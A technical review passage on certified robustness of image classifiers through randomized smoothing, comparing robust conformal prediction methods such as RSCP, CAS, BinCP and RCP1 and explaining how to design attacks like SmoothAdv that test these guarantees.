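3. **Dirichlet probabilities.** A formula called the Laplace bridge replaces the resulting distribution of probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to 1. The formula ignores correlations between the logits.

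The method draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes little compute, and counts how often label c has the highest probability. It then applies the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius formula as usual. Certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, the method cut certification time for a compact network from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

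The half-space bound requires a lower bound on the share of votes that the base classifier gives to c on real noisy copies, but the Clopper–Pearson step here bounds a share of Dirichlet samples. Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, although this step accounts for the randomness of those samples but not for any of the three approximations.

The paper's theorem on the approximation error covers only the step that replaces the Gaussian model with the Dirichlet distribution. The theorem assumes that the logits vary little, and it contains a constant that the method never computes. Its proof also sets the Dirichlet parameters by a different rule from the one in the algorithm. Even with a complete error bound, the algorithm would have to reduce L before converting it to a radius, which it does not do. The linear approximation is also doubtful because it assumes small noise,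 while at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

The paper's results suggest that the approximation fails badly. At σ = 0.5, a certificate for a radius of 0.5 implies that the label gets at least 84% of the noisy votes. Lin and colleagues report such certificates, with correct labels, for 81.1% of CIFAR-10 images, using a network trained without noise. When they ran the standard procedure on a network trained without noise, it certified only 6.2% of images at a radius of 0.12, which requires about 60% of the votes. At radius 0, the approximation certified 85.4% of images and the standard procedure 8.4%. Sampling error can't explain this difference, because 100,000 votes are enough to estimate a share to within about half a percentage point. For most of these images, the label does not get the share of votes that the calculation predicts.

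Training with noise, which makes the real votes more stable, gives further evidence. It raised the standard procedure's figure at radius 0 from 8.4% to 63.4%, but the figures for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing went down slightly.

If the system instead returned the calculation's top label without a vote, the half-space bound would not apply, because that label comes from a single pass through an undefended network rather than an average over noisy copies. Lin and colleagues report no attack on their certified images. Even without an attack, an evaluator could test the certificates by running the network on 1,000 noisy copies of each certified image and checking whether it returns the certified label as often as the radius implies.

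### Proxy certificates and the false-approval rate

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also uses only one noisy copy per certificate, but its stated guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Its proxy certificate either approves or rejects the label of a received input. The system finds the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input, then makes one more noisy copy and approves the label if the base classifier's confidence in it on that copy exceeds a threshold λ. This takes 51 passes through the network, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary certificate in the same experiments.

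A false approval occurs when the attacker has changed the label and the proxy approves it anyway. The guarantee limits the marginal false-approval rate to a tolerance τ, set to 5% in most of the experiments. This rate is the probability of a false approval over the random draw of the calibration set, the clean input and the noise, when the attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each input. As with marginal coverage, a proxy certificate can meet the limit and still fail every time on some images, if it rarely fails on the others.

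The false-approval rate is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. If the proxy approves half of all inputs and the rate is 5%, one in ten approvals is false.

To choose λ, the system needs a calibration set of n clean inputs, which need no labels but must be exchangeable with the clean test input. It runs the ordinary certificate on each of them. An input that passes cannot contribute a false approval, since no perturbation in the ball changes its label. For every other input, the system draws one noisy copy and checks whether the proxy would approve it. It then takes the lowest λ for which

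(1 + number of uncertified inputs approved)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ).

The right-hand side is the tolerance lowered by the half-space bound. It is 2.7% when τ = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, so with 500 calibration inputs, the proxy may approve at most 12 that lack a certificate.

The tolerance is lowered because calibration uses clean inputs, and an attacker can raise the proxy's probability of approval. The half-space bound limits the increase for each input. This limit is a concave function of the original probability, so for a given average, the attacker gains most when all inputs have the same probability. An average of 2.7% on clean inputs can therefore rise to at most 5% under attack.

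The lowered tolerance becomes very small at larger radii, falling to 0.41% at r = 0.5. Calibration then needs at least 244 inputs. With fewer, the 1 in the numerator alone puts the fraction over the limit, and the proxy approves nothing. At r = 0.75 the minimum is about 1,200 inputs.

### What the proxy gains and loses

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with a ResNet-50 network and σ = 0.5, the proxy approved 56.11% of inputs, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.06%. When only correct labels are counted, the figures were 48.53% and 56.08%. The false-approval rate was 2.29%, below the 5% tolerance. The gap widens with the radius. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29.01% of inputs and ordinary smoothing certified 54.65%.

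A system can also run the ordinary certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. At a radius of 0.14, this approved 72.35% of inputs with an average of 829 passes. That is exactly 2.29 percentage points above the ordinary certificate's 70.06%, which shows that Zargarbashi and colleagues count a false approval on clean data whenever the proxy approves an input that the ordinary certificate refuses. Some of these inputs may be robust, so the count may overstate the proxy's errors.

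The false-approval rate varies with class and confidence. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, it averaged 2.8% over all classes, but about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer were false by this count, compared with 4% for ships. The rate was 10% to 11% for inputs whose confidence was just above the threshold and 0.1% for the most confident tenth. A user who acts on individual approvals should therefore check the confidence as well as the decision.

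The measured false-approval rate exceeded the 5% tolerance in one setting, reaching 5.79% for a vision transformer combined with a denoising model on ImageNet at radius 0. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the average rate over calibration sets and allows the rate for any single set to exceed that limit. At radius 0, calibration also needs no margin for an attacker, so it targets exactly 5%, and a result slightly above 5% is about as likely as one below. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured the variation on CIFAR-10 by drawing 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each. The rate at radius 0 averaged 5.00% with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points, so 5.79% would be an ordinary result there.

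An average false-approval rate clearly above 5% over many calibration sets would be evidence against the guarantee. Even if the guarantee holds, an operator with one unlucky set can have a high false-approval rate until someone recalibrates the system, because a deployed system keeps its threshold.

### Fresh noise for a chosen threshold

Using one noisy copy per calibration input takes little compute but gives conservative results, because it requires assuming the worst distribution of approval probabilities. A more compute-intensive variant estimates the probability for each calibration input from up to 20,000 noise samples and applies the half-space bound to each one separately. For the vision transformer, this raised the share of approved inputs from 37.5% to 49.8% at a radius of 0.5. At 0.75, it approved 38.9% of inputs, while the single-copy version approved none.

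The variant has the same selection problem as choosing a label and bounding its votes on the same batch, but with many more candidates. A Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a threshold fixed in advance. If the system searches through thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, it is more likely to pick one whose estimate happens to be too low.

Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore split the noise samples. They use one part to find a candidate threshold, by any search method. The system then checks the candidate once on fresh noise. If the check fails, the proxy approves nothing, and another attempt would require dividing the allowed failure probability between the attempts.

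The calibration images can be reused, but the noise must be new. The proof uses an ideal system that sets its threshold by the usual rule from the exact approval probabilities, so the ordinary calibration argument applies to it. Whenever the new noise gives valid bounds for all images, a candidate threshold that passes the check is at least as strict as the ideal one. The method lowers its target by the probability that at least one bound fails.

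### The attack on proxy certificates

An appendix to the paper tests the proxy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. For each test image, a version of PGD aimed at smoothed classifiers searched the ball for a damaging perturbation. The authors then ran the proxy on the perturbed image and repeated the test with two calibration sets. The average results were:

| Radius | Inputs approved | False-approval rate |
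|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.83% | 1.91% |
| 0.06 | 55.47% | 0.69% |
| 0.12 | 44.88% | 0.69% |
| 0.25 | 27.78% | 0.26% |
| 0.50 | 10.50% | 0.09% |

At radii of 0.75 and above, calibration failed and the proxy rejected everything. A variant that uses even less compute takes both the label and the approval from one noisy copy and needs no ordinary certificate for calibration. It came closer to the tolerance, with 4.86% at radius 0 and 2.72% at radius 0.12.

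All these rates are below 5%, as the guarantee requires, but the test is not severe. At radius 0 the attacker cannot change the image, so the 1.91% must come from something other than the attack, such as labels that vary with the noise or approvals that would fail under the ordinary certificate. The rate falls at larger radii partly because the stricter threshold leaves fewer approvals of any kind. The paper also describes the attack as an attempt to break randomised smoothing, which means changing the label. A false approval requires high confidence in the new label as well, so an attack designed to do both could produce more false approvals.

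## Constructing prediction sets with guaranteed coverage under attack

To guarantee coverage under attack, a prediction set must include enough extra labels to allow for the largest drop an attacker could cause in the true label's score. It should include no more than that, because a long list of labels is of little use. The methods below differ mainly in how they bound this drop and how often they run the network.

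The running example uses an attack radius of r = 0.25, a noise level of σ = 0.5 and a target coverage of 90%. Since r/σ = 0.5, an attack within this radius cannot lower a smoothed value p below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.5), by the half-space bound.

### Two places to correct for the attacker

Suppose a system calibrates its threshold q on clean images so that the prediction set for a clean input x contains the true label with probability at least 90%. If the system can build a set for the received input x̃ that is certain to include every label in the set for x, this new set contains the true label whenever the set for x does. Its coverage is therefore also at least 90%, however the attacker chose x̃ within the ball.

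A system can make this correction at test time by keeping every label whose upper bound at the clean input is at least q. Every label in the clean input's set has a score of at least q, so its upper bound is also at least q.

Alternatively, the system can correct for attacks during calibration by setting the threshold from lower bounds on the true labels' scores under attack. It then scores received images in the usual way. If the same lower bound were computed for the clean test image, it would be exchangeable with those of the calibration images, so it would reach the threshold with probability at least 90%. The true label's score at x̃ is never below this bound, so it reaches the threshold whenever the bound does.

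Correcting at test time requires one bound per label for every test image, or 1,000 bounds for each ImageNet photograph. Correcting at calibration requires one bound per calibration image, computed only once. Zargarbashi and colleagues timed both versions of their 2024 method on CIFAR-10 with 204 calibration images and 100 test images. The calibration version took 0.94 seconds and the test-time version took 3.08 seconds. These times cannot include running the network, because 10,000 noisy copies of each image would require about three million passes.

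For some methods, the two corrections give identical sets. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski proved this for any bound that depends only on the smoothed value, if applying the upper bound and then the lower bound returns the original value. The half-space bound has this property because adding r/σ and then subtracting it returns the original value. The system can then skip the individual bounds and lower the threshold once.

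### RSCP lowers the threshold for an average score

Gendler and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), in 2022. It takes any conformity score between 0 and 1, such as the softmax score, and averages it over noisy copies of the image.

1. **Smooth.** For each calibration image, average the true label's score over m noisy copies.
2. **Calibrate.** Take the threshold q from these averages as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
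3. **Correct.** Lower the threshold to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ).
4. **Predict.** Average each label's score over m new noisy copies of the received input, and keep the labels that reach the lowered threshold.

If calibration gives a threshold of 0.30 in the example, RSCP lowers it to 0.153. A label with an average score of 0.20 on the received input falls below the original threshold, but its average on the clean input could be as high as 0.37. The label might therefore belong to the clean input's set, so RSCP has to keep it.

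Gendler and colleagues apply Φ⁻¹ to the average score before calibration. On that scale, an attacker can change any score by at most r/σ, so the correction subtracts 0.5. Nearly all the computation is in the m network passes for each image, although each pass gives the scores of all labels at once.

RSCP's guarantee assumes exact averages, but the original method doesn't correct for the error from estimating them by sampling. Later work added a correction, which makes the prediction sets much larger. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the corrected RSCP returned almost all ten labels at large radii, even with 10,000 noisy copies per image.

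### CAS uses the whole distribution of scores

RSCP treats labels with the same average score alike, although some are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one label scores exactly 0.30 on every noisy copy, and another scores 1 on 30% of the copies and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.30, so RSCP allows for both averages falling to 0.153. An attack could lower the second label's average that far, but it cannot change the first's, because shifting the noise only changes how often each score occurs, and the first label has only one score.

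CAS (CDF-aware sets) uses this difference. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the share of noisy scores at or below each level. Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the half-space bound to this share separately at many levels, following a method that Kumar and colleagues developed to certify a classifier's confidence.

The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under a curve that shows the share of noisy scores above each level. To find how low the average could fall, CAS lowers every point on this curve by the half-space bound and computes the remaining area. Suppose a label scores 0.2 on half of its noisy copies and 0.4 on the other half, so its average is again 0.30. No attack can push its scores below 0.2, but an attacker can reduce the share above 0.2 from 50% to 30.9%. The average can therefore fall only to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.309 = 0.262, instead of 0.153.

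In practice, CAS uses a finite grid of levels and rounds each score to whichever end of its interval keeps the bound valid. A finer grid tightens the bound with little extra computation.

The calibration version of CAS has these steps:

1. For each calibration image, score the true label on m noisy copies and record the distribution of the scores.
2. From this distribution, compute the lowest average score that an attacker could cause.
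3. Set the threshold from these lowest averages in the usual way.
4. Average each label's score over new noisy copies of the received input, and keep the labels that reach the threshold.

CAS can't lower a common threshold as RSCP does, because two images with the same average can have different lower bounds. Its sampling correction sets aside a small failure probability η and raises the calibration target from 1 − α to 1 − α + η. Half of η allows for errors in the calibration distributions, and the other half allows for errors in the test averages. The second half must cover every label, which makes the correction large when there are many classes.

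Without sampling corrections, CAS returned smaller sets than RSCP in every comparison that Zargarbashi and colleagues ran. RSCP's sets were two or three times as large at larger radii on ImageNet. These experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per image. With far fewer copies, the sampling correction cancels much of the gain. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that the sets grow quickly below about 2,000 copies on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, CAS returned all 1,000 labels with 2,000 copies and a 90% coverage target.

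### BinCP counts noisy scores above a cut

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski designed binarised conformal prediction, or BinCP, to need fewer noisy copies. It checks whether the label's score on each copy reaches a threshold τ, instead of averaging the scores. When the probabilities are known exactly, the method has five steps.

1. Fix a required share of noisy copies. For images, the authors used 60%.
2. For each calibration image, find the highest cut that the true label's score reaches on at least 60% of the noisy copies.
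3. Treat these cuts as conformity scores and take τ as their calibration threshold.
4. Lower the required share from 60% to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ), which is 40.3% in the example.
5. For the received input, keep every label whose score reaches τ on at least 40.3% of new noisy copies.

Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary split conformal prediction with an unusual score. They ensure that, with probability at least 90%, the true label's score reaches τ on at least 60% of the noisy copies of the clean test image. When this happens, the half-space bound guarantees that that share stays at least 40.3% throughout the ball, so the true label stays in the set.

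BinCP computes the half-space bound once, for the required share, and uses the result for every image and label. Since it only compares scores with τ, the scores don't have to lie between 0 and 1, so it can use the network's raw logits. Small changes to the required share of 60% made no difference in the experiments.

A real system can sample only m noisy copies, so it must also correct for sampling error. BinCP replaces the 60% with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound before applying the half-space bound. At test time, it compares the result with an upper bound on each label's share. It divides the failure probability η equally among the n calibration images and all the labels, and calibrates at 1 − α + η.

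This correction can matter more than the attacker. With η = 1%, 200 calibration images, ten labels and 150 noisy copies, the 60% becomes 43.8%, and the half-space bound lowers that to 25.6%. After the allowance for error at test time, a label needs to reach the cut on only 19 of the 150 copies, or about 13%. With 2,000 copies, it needs to reach the cut on about 32% of them, much closer to the 40.3% required with exact probabilities.

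CAS and RSCP need a larger allowance for sampling error with the same number of copies, because they estimate averages or whole distributions of continuous scores. The Clopper–Pearson bound is designed for yes-or-no counts and is usually tighter than the general inequalities for averages. In a simulation with normally distributed scores and a cut of 0.6 or more, its error with 100 samples was smaller than that of a standard bound on the average with 250. The ImageNet results fit this explanation. CAS and BinCP gave sets of similar size without sampling corrections, but adding the corrections made CAS's sets much larger and BinCP's only slightly larger.

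For attacks with an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, BinCP can avoid sampling error. A form of smoothing with uniform noise lets it compute the required shares exactly, so it needs no correction.

### RCP1 uses one noisy copy

RSCP, CAS and BinCP all estimate a smoothed quantity for each image and then allow for the estimation error. In RCP1 (robust conformal prediction with one sample), Zargarbashi and colleagues instead apply the half-space bound directly to the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, so they don't need this estimate.

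1. **Raise the target.** Replace 1 − α by 1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).
2. **Calibrate.** Add noise once to each calibration image, score the true label on the noisy copy, and take the threshold q that gives coverage 1 − α′.
3. **Predict.** Add new noise once to the received input and keep the labels with scores of at least q.

In the example, RCP1 calibrates at 96.3% instead of 90%, so with 200 calibration images, the threshold is the seventh-lowest noisy score instead of the twentieth-lowest.

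The proof has to show that no attack within the ball can reduce coverage from 96.3% to below 90%. The half-space lower bound is g(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

The system adds noise to the calibration images and the clean test image in the same way, so their noisy scores are exchangeable. Ordinary split conformal prediction therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α′ on clean images, averaged over images and noise.

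If the calibration images, their noise and the test image are fixed, the threshold q is fixed too, and only the test noise is random. Let β be the probability, over this noise, that the true label's score on the clean test image reaches q. β varies from image to image, but by the previous step its average is at least 1 − α′.

Whether the true label's score reaches q is a yes-or-no function of the noisy input. The half-space bound applies to any such function, so after a perturbation of length r or less, the score still reaches q with probability at least g(β). This holds even if the attacker knows q and chooses the perturbation to suit the image.

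**Averaging.** The coverage under attack is at least the average of g(β), and convexity relates this to g at the average β:

E[g(β)] ≥ g(E[β]) ≥ g(1 − α′) = 1 − α.

The first inequality is Jensen's inequality, which holds because g is convex. The second holds because g is increasing, and the equality follows from the choice of α′. In the example, g(0.963) is 0.90.

A function is convex if its slope never decreases. The slope of g is exp(a·r/σ − r²/(2σ²)), where a = Φ⁻¹(β). This slope grows with β, so g is convex. Zargarbashi and colleagues also prove convexity for other kinds of noise by writing the bound as the maximum of a family of straight lines.

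The averaging step of the proof needs convexity because only the average of β is known, not how β varies between images. Suppose the average is 0.9. If every image has β = 0.9, an attacker can reduce the coverage to 78.3%. If half the images have β = 1 and the other half have β = 0.8, coverage stays at 100% on the first half and can fall to 63.4% on the second, so the average is at least 81.7%. As with proxy certificates, the worst case is when every image has the same value.

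The same calculation gives the guarantee for uncorrected smoothed sets. If a system uses one noisy copy per image but calibrates at 90%, its coverage under attack is guaranteed only to be at least 78.3%. An implementer could produce these sets by accident, because the pseudocode in the RCP1 paper computes the stricter level 1 − α′ but then takes the calibration quantile at the original α. The accompanying text is correct.

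### What RCP1 gives up

With BinCP, a true label in the clean input's set stays in the set throughout the ball, unless the sampling bounds fail. With RCP1, the attacker can make the true label less likely to appear in the set for some images, as long as average coverage stays above the target. For example, an image's coverage probability could fall from 0.8 on the clean input to 0.63 under attack. RCP1's guarantee also relies on fresh noise, as explained in the discussion of the threat model.

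The prediction sets depend on the noise, so two runs on the same photograph can return different sets. On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues found much more variation with RCP1 than with BinCP using 150 noisy copies. This variation does not affect average coverage, but a user who runs the method several times and keeps the smallest set loses the guarantee.

RCP1 also needs more calibration images at larger radii. At r = 0.75 and σ = 0.5, a 90% coverage target requires calibrating at 99.73%, which takes at least 369 images. The CIFAR-10 experiments used about 205, so RCP1 returned all ten labels. With an 85% target, calibration needs only about 180 images, and the average set size was 6.3. The failure at the 90% target therefore comes from the small calibration set and is weak evidence of how well the method works at that radius.

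Because the proof concerns the probability of coverage, not the score, it also applies to regression, where the prediction is a range of numbers. A related version limits other kinds of error. In one experiment, it marked pedestrians in street photographs while missing at most 15% of their pixels on average. Keeping this limit under attacks of radius 0.06 required increasing the marked area from 19% to 25% of the image.

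### Set sizes and running times

The CIFAR-10 results for the running example come from two papers that used networks Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. The set sizes for CAS and for BinCP with 2,000 copies are from Zargarbashi and Bojchevski. The others are from Zargarbashi and colleagues, who published BinCP's sizes as differences from RCP1's.

| Method | Noisy copies per image | Average set size |
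|---|---|---|
| CAS | 2,000 | 3.27 |
| BinCP | 2,000 | 2.84 |
| BinCP | 200 | 3.48 |
| BinCP | 150 | 3.83 |
| BinCP | 100 | 4.17 |
| BinCP | 50 | 5.5 |
| BinCP | 40 | about 10 |
| RCP1 | 1 | 3.74 |

The BinCP paper emphasises that the method works with 150 noisy copies on CIFAR-10. In this setting, reducing the number of copies from 2,000 to 150 adds about one label to the average prediction set. RCP1 matches BinCP with 150 to 200 copies, but BinCP is clearly better with 2,000.

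All three methods cover more than 90% of clean images because their prediction sets allow for an attack. With 2,000 copies each, BinCP covered 96.2% and CAS covered 97.4%. RCP1 covered 96.6%, close to the 96.3% at which it calibrates.

The best noise level depends on the method. At r = 0.25, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the average set size of BinCP with 2,000 copies from 2.84 to 2.39, because the network recognises images better under weaker noise. RCP1's average rises from 3.74 to 4.18 because, with r/σ = 1, it has to calibrate at 98.9%, and this stricter target outweighs the gain from clearer images. Comparing the methods only at a noise level that suits one of them would therefore be misleading.

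The network should also be trained with the same noise level used for smoothing. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski smoothed with σ = 0.25 but used a network trained at σ = 0.12, CAS returned all ten labels at r = 0.25 and BinCP returned 6.3 on average. With a network trained at σ = 0.25, CAS averaged 2.79 labels and BinCP 2.39. The guarantee holds in both cases, so measuring coverage alone would not reveal the mismatch.

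Sets are much larger on ImageNet. In the running example, RCP1 returned 34 labels on average with a ResNet-50 network. About 43% of the sets had ten labels or fewer, and 8% had at most one label. Zargarbashi and colleagues found RCP1's ImageNet sets similar in size to those BinCP produces using 64 to 128 noisy copies.

RCP1 saves the most computing time on big networks. One test used a system that removes noise from the image with a diffusion model and then classifies it with a vision transformer. On an H-100 graphics card, this system takes an estimated 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images with one noisy copy each, and 71 minutes with 128 copies each. RCP1 users can use some of the time saved to run a better network. Even with this large system, RCP1 took less time than BinCP with ResNet-50 and many noisy copies, and the better network made the prediction sets smaller.

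### Verified networks

Two other methods calculate how far the network's own output could change, rather than averaging its score over random noise. Both need access to the network's structure and weights (white-box access), whereas smoothing only needs to run the network on chosen inputs.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over a whole ball of inputs. The fastest verifiers compute the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer, from the possible range of each input value. These bounds are valid but can be very loose because the ranges tend to widen at each layer. Other verifiers compute the exact bounds but take much longer.

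The method, VRCP, has two versions. VRCP-I uses the verifier at test time to find the highest score each label could have had at the clean input. VRCP-C uses the verifier during calibration to find the lowest score an attacker could give each true label. After calibration, VRCP-C needs only one ordinary network pass per image. Both versions extend to regression and work with any distance for which a verifier exists, including ℓ∞.

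On CIFAR-10, Jeary and colleagues found that VRCP produced smaller sets than RSCP with a sampling correction. They tested a radius of 0.02, less than a tenth of the 0.25 in the running example, but used σ = 0.04 for RSCP, which gives the same r/σ of 0.5. RSCP therefore had to lower its threshold by as much as in the running example, and the sampling correction enlarged its sets further.

BinCP, however, produced smaller sets than VRCP. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski quote an average of about 4.45 labels for VRCP at r = 0.02 and report that BinCP's sets are less than half that size at the same radius. The two results come from different networks, and BinCP needs many passes per image while VRCP-C needs one, so the difference does not show how much smoothing itself contributes.

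### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Verification takes much more computation as networks grow. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) avoid verification in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L·d. If a conformity score has a known Lipschitz constant L, no attack of radius r can lower the score by more than L·r, and the system can correct for this with almost no extra computation.

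With L = 1 and a threshold of 0.30, the corrected threshold is 0.28 at a radius of 0.02 but only 0.05 at a radius of 0.25. Smoothing also limits how fast a score can change. At σ = 0.5, a smoothed score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.8 per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. The Lipschitz approach gets its limit from the design of the network, so it doesn't need to average over noisy copies of the input. The provable constant for an ordinary network is usually far too large to be useful, so the authors use networks built to have a constant of 1.

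Their method, lip-rcp, takes about as long as ordinary conformal prediction, and they applied it to ImageNet as well as to smaller datasets. They report smaller sets than earlier methods on medium and large problems, although their work was independent of BinCP. One can also use the same bounds to audit ordinary prediction sets without enlarging them. The audit uses a separate set of labelled images to compute limits on coverage under attack, which hold for all radii at once with a stated probability.

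Zargarbashi and colleagues later compared RCP1 with both noise-free methods at small radii on CIFAR-10 and found that RCP1 produced smaller sets. All three methods can run with one pass per test image. However, the comparison used published results for the other two methods, while RCP1 ran with a denoiser and a vision transformer that was 97.9% accurate on clean images. Part of RCP1's advantage may therefore come from its stronger network.

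Unlike smoothing, VRCP and lip-rcp give bounds that hold with certainty for the network's own scores, so they need neither a sampling correction nor secret noise. If the score involves no random numbers, as with the softmax probability, the same input always gives the same set, and an attacker gains nothing by submitting it again.

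## Designing attacks on smoothed classifiers and their prediction sets

An attack tests a guarantee only if it targets the quantity the guarantee bounds. For a smoothed classifier, this is the share of noisy copies of the input that the base classifier assigns to a given label. For a prediction set, it is either the true label's average score over the noisy copies or the share of copies on which that score reaches a threshold. Ordinary PGD targets the base classifier's output on a single image, so an evaluator has to change PGD's objective.

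### Why attacks on the base classifier are weak tests

PGD on the base classifier searches for a point x̃ that this classifier misclassifies, but the smoothed classifier hardly ever runs the base classifier near x̃. At σ = 0.5, the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie at a Euclidean distance of about 28 from it, while the attack may have moved the image by only 0.25. If the base classifier errs only in a small region around x̃, the attack leaves the smoothed classifier's vote almost unchanged.

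Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, measured how much the surroundings of an adversarial point matter. They ran PGD repeatedly on base networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and drew a box around the adversarial points they found. They shrank the box until a neural network verifier could prove that every input inside gets the wrong label. They then attacked the smoothed classifier with the centre of this box, moved back into the allowed ball if necessary.

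To compare attacks, Dimitrov and colleagues ran Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure at the attacked point and recorded the certified radius of the wrong label, which grows with that label's share of the vote. By this measure, single PGD points were on average 16% to 48% as strong as the box centres, depending on the network. Both kinds of point came from attacking the base network without noise. They suggest that the box centres did better because adversarial inputs are denser around them.

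The method needs a verifier, so it works only for small networks. The largest network tested had about 62,000 neurons. The comparison also omits attacks that target the smoothed classifier directly, which are easier to run and work on networks of any size.

### The loss of the average and the average loss

Salman and colleagues designed such an attack, called SmoothAdv. Let F_y(z) be the softmax probability that the base classifier gives the true label y on an input z. SmoothAdv averages this probability over the noise and then takes the loss. It looks for the x̃ in the ball that maximises

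**−log E[F_y(x̃ + ε)].**

Cohen and colleagues had earlier attacked their own smoothed classifiers with a similar formula that takes the loss first and then averages:

**E[−log F_y(x̃ + ε)].**

The order matters because the logarithm makes the loss very large when a probability is close to zero. Suppose there are only two noisy copies, and the true label has probability 0.9 on one and 0.01 on the other. An attacker can make one of two changes:

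| Change | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 2.36 |
| Lower 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.450 | 4.66 |
| Lower 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.205 | 2.76 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss over noisy copies of an input gains more from lowering the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 on one copy than from lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 on another. But the base classifier already gets the first copy wrong, so lowering that probability further barely affects the smoothed output. The change from 0.9 to 0.4 increases SmoothAdv's objective more.

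The gradients differ in the same way. With m noise samples, the average loss weights every copy's loss gradient equally, by 1/m. SmoothAdv weights each copy's gradient by F_y on that copy divided by the sum of F_y over all copies. In the example, these weights are 98.9% for the copy that the base classifier still gets right and 1.1% for the other. Salman and colleagues describe the average-loss attack as a search for an adversarial example of the base classifier that remains adversarial under noise, which is a different problem from defeating the smoothed classifier.

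Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the average loss was not the objective of interest. To cause a misclassification, an attacker needs some other label to get at least as many votes as the true one. Because they left effective attacks on smoothing outside the paper's scope, their result is weak evidence of how well smoothing resists a good attack.

SmoothAdv also targets the votes only indirectly, by lowering the true label's average probability. If the true label has probability 0.55 on 60% of the copies and 0 on the rest, its average is only 0.33, but it still wins the vote. Attacking the vote share directly is difficult because each vote is 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Salman and colleagues found that attacking the average probability also produces good attacks on the vote.

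They also describe an adjustable version that multiplies the logits by a number β before applying the softmax. As β grows, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 and their average approaches the vote share, but the search becomes harder. They did not test whether a larger β gives a stronger attack. A smaller β may help if the softmax is so close to 1 on every copy that the gradient almost vanishes.

### How many noise samples the gradient needs

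The attacker cannot compute the average over all noise exactly, so SmoothAdv draws m noise samples, averages F_y over them, and differentiates the negative logarithm of this average. Salman and colleagues point out that the resulting gradient is biased. But the logarithm changes only the gradient's length, so the bias has no effect when the attack normalises each step.

Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv with 20 steps of PGD and between 1 and 128 noise samples on the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained. With one sample, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It became stronger as they added samples, but they saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128.

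Using one sample probably weakens the attack because the gradient describes the base classifier at a single, randomly shifted image. A perturbation that works for that shift may not work for others. The choice of 128 samples comes from one dataset and one kind of network, so an evaluator working with larger images or a different σ should double the number of samples until accuracy under attack stops falling.

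An attack with 20 steps and 128 samples needs 2,560 gradient computations per image. Even if each takes three times as long as an ordinary network pass, the attack requires less than a tenth of the computation for a standard certificate with 100,000 samples. An evaluator with enough compute to certify an image can therefore attack it several times.

Salman and colleagues also tried a method that needs no gradient of the network. For Gaussian noise, the gradient of the average equals

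E[(ε/σ²)·F_y(x̃ + ε)],

so the attacker can estimate it by multiplying each noise sample by the network's output and averaging. This also works if F_y is a yes-or-no vote, so it could in principle attack the vote share directly. In practice the attack was quite weak, and Salman and colleagues suspected that the estimate varies too much.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the true gradient of a vote share has a length of at most 0.8. If the label holds half the vote, a gradient estimate from 128 samples typically has a random error of length about 7. Reducing that error to 0.8 would take nearly 10,000 samples at every step. This attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

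### Steps, restarts and budget

The published settings are a reasonable starting point:

| Setting | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Average loss | Loss of the average |
| Dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Steps (T) | 20 | 20 |
| Noise samples per step | 1,000 | 1 to 128 |
| Step size | 0.1 | 2r/T |

**Step size.** With a fixed step of 0.1, the attack can travel a total distance of 2 in 20 steps, enough to reach the edge of most balls of interest. At a radius of 0.25, however, each step covers 40% of the radius, which is too coarse for the search to settle on the worst point. A step of 2r/T, for radius r and T steps, scales with the radius and would be 0.025 here.

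**Number of steps.** An evaluator should repeat the attack with twice as many steps on part of the test set. If accuracy falls noticeably, the original attack had not converged.

When Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to train classifiers, they kept the same noise samples for all steps of an attack because they expected this to stabilise the search. But the perturbation can overfit to those samples. Drawing new noise at each step avoids this but makes the search less stable, so it's worth trying both.

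**Restarts.** Smoothing removes narrow peaks from the loss but may leave several broad ones. Checking for this takes little compute: a few restarts from random points in the ball, each with its own noise, are enough. If they all reach about the same vote share, more restarts are unlikely to help.

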